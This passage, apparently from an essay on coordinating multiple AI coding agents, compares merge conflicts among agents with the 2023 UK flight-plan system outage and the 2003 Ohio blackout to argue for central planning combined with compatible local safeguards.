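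The drop in conflicts partly reflects a drop in the number of changes. The old system made about 70 times as many changes per hour as the new one, with roughly one conflict per change. If the new system kept a steady pace, it had at most about one conflict for every two changes. Most of the improvement may have come from agents making far fewer unnecessary changes. Cursor also altered many parts of the system at once, and both versions had planners, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one mechanism.

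A coordinator can also stop altogether. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a plan containing two distant waypoints with the same name. The software could not work out the route and shut down to avoid passing on bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan, so both were down within about 20 seconds. Staff had to process flight plans by hand and restrict traffic to a level they could manage, which disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. Safety was not affected, because controllers could still keep airborne aircraft apart.

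Two identical coordinators offer little protection against a fault they share. Lin reports something similar with agents that review code. No single reviewer caught everything, but reviewers with different information or models complemented each other.

Silent failures are more dangerous because nobody knows to slow down. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working without any indication, and for more than an hour the operators did not realize how badly their network was deteriorating. Automatic relays then disconnected one power line after another. The relays worked locally, each following its own rules to protect its own line, but together they did not protect the grid, because every disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

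Aviation and power grids divide control in a similar way. The central layer plans minutes ahead with a view of the whole system, and the local layer acts within seconds on what it can measure itself. The local layer protects the system only if its actions are compatible, as TCAS orders are and the Ohio relays' actions were not. There must also be a fixed rule for which layer prevails when the two conflict. Coding agents have no local layer as good as these, because an agent's own tests cannot detect conflicts with others' work. They benefited most when a planner or a person divided the work in advance so that fewer conflicts could arise.
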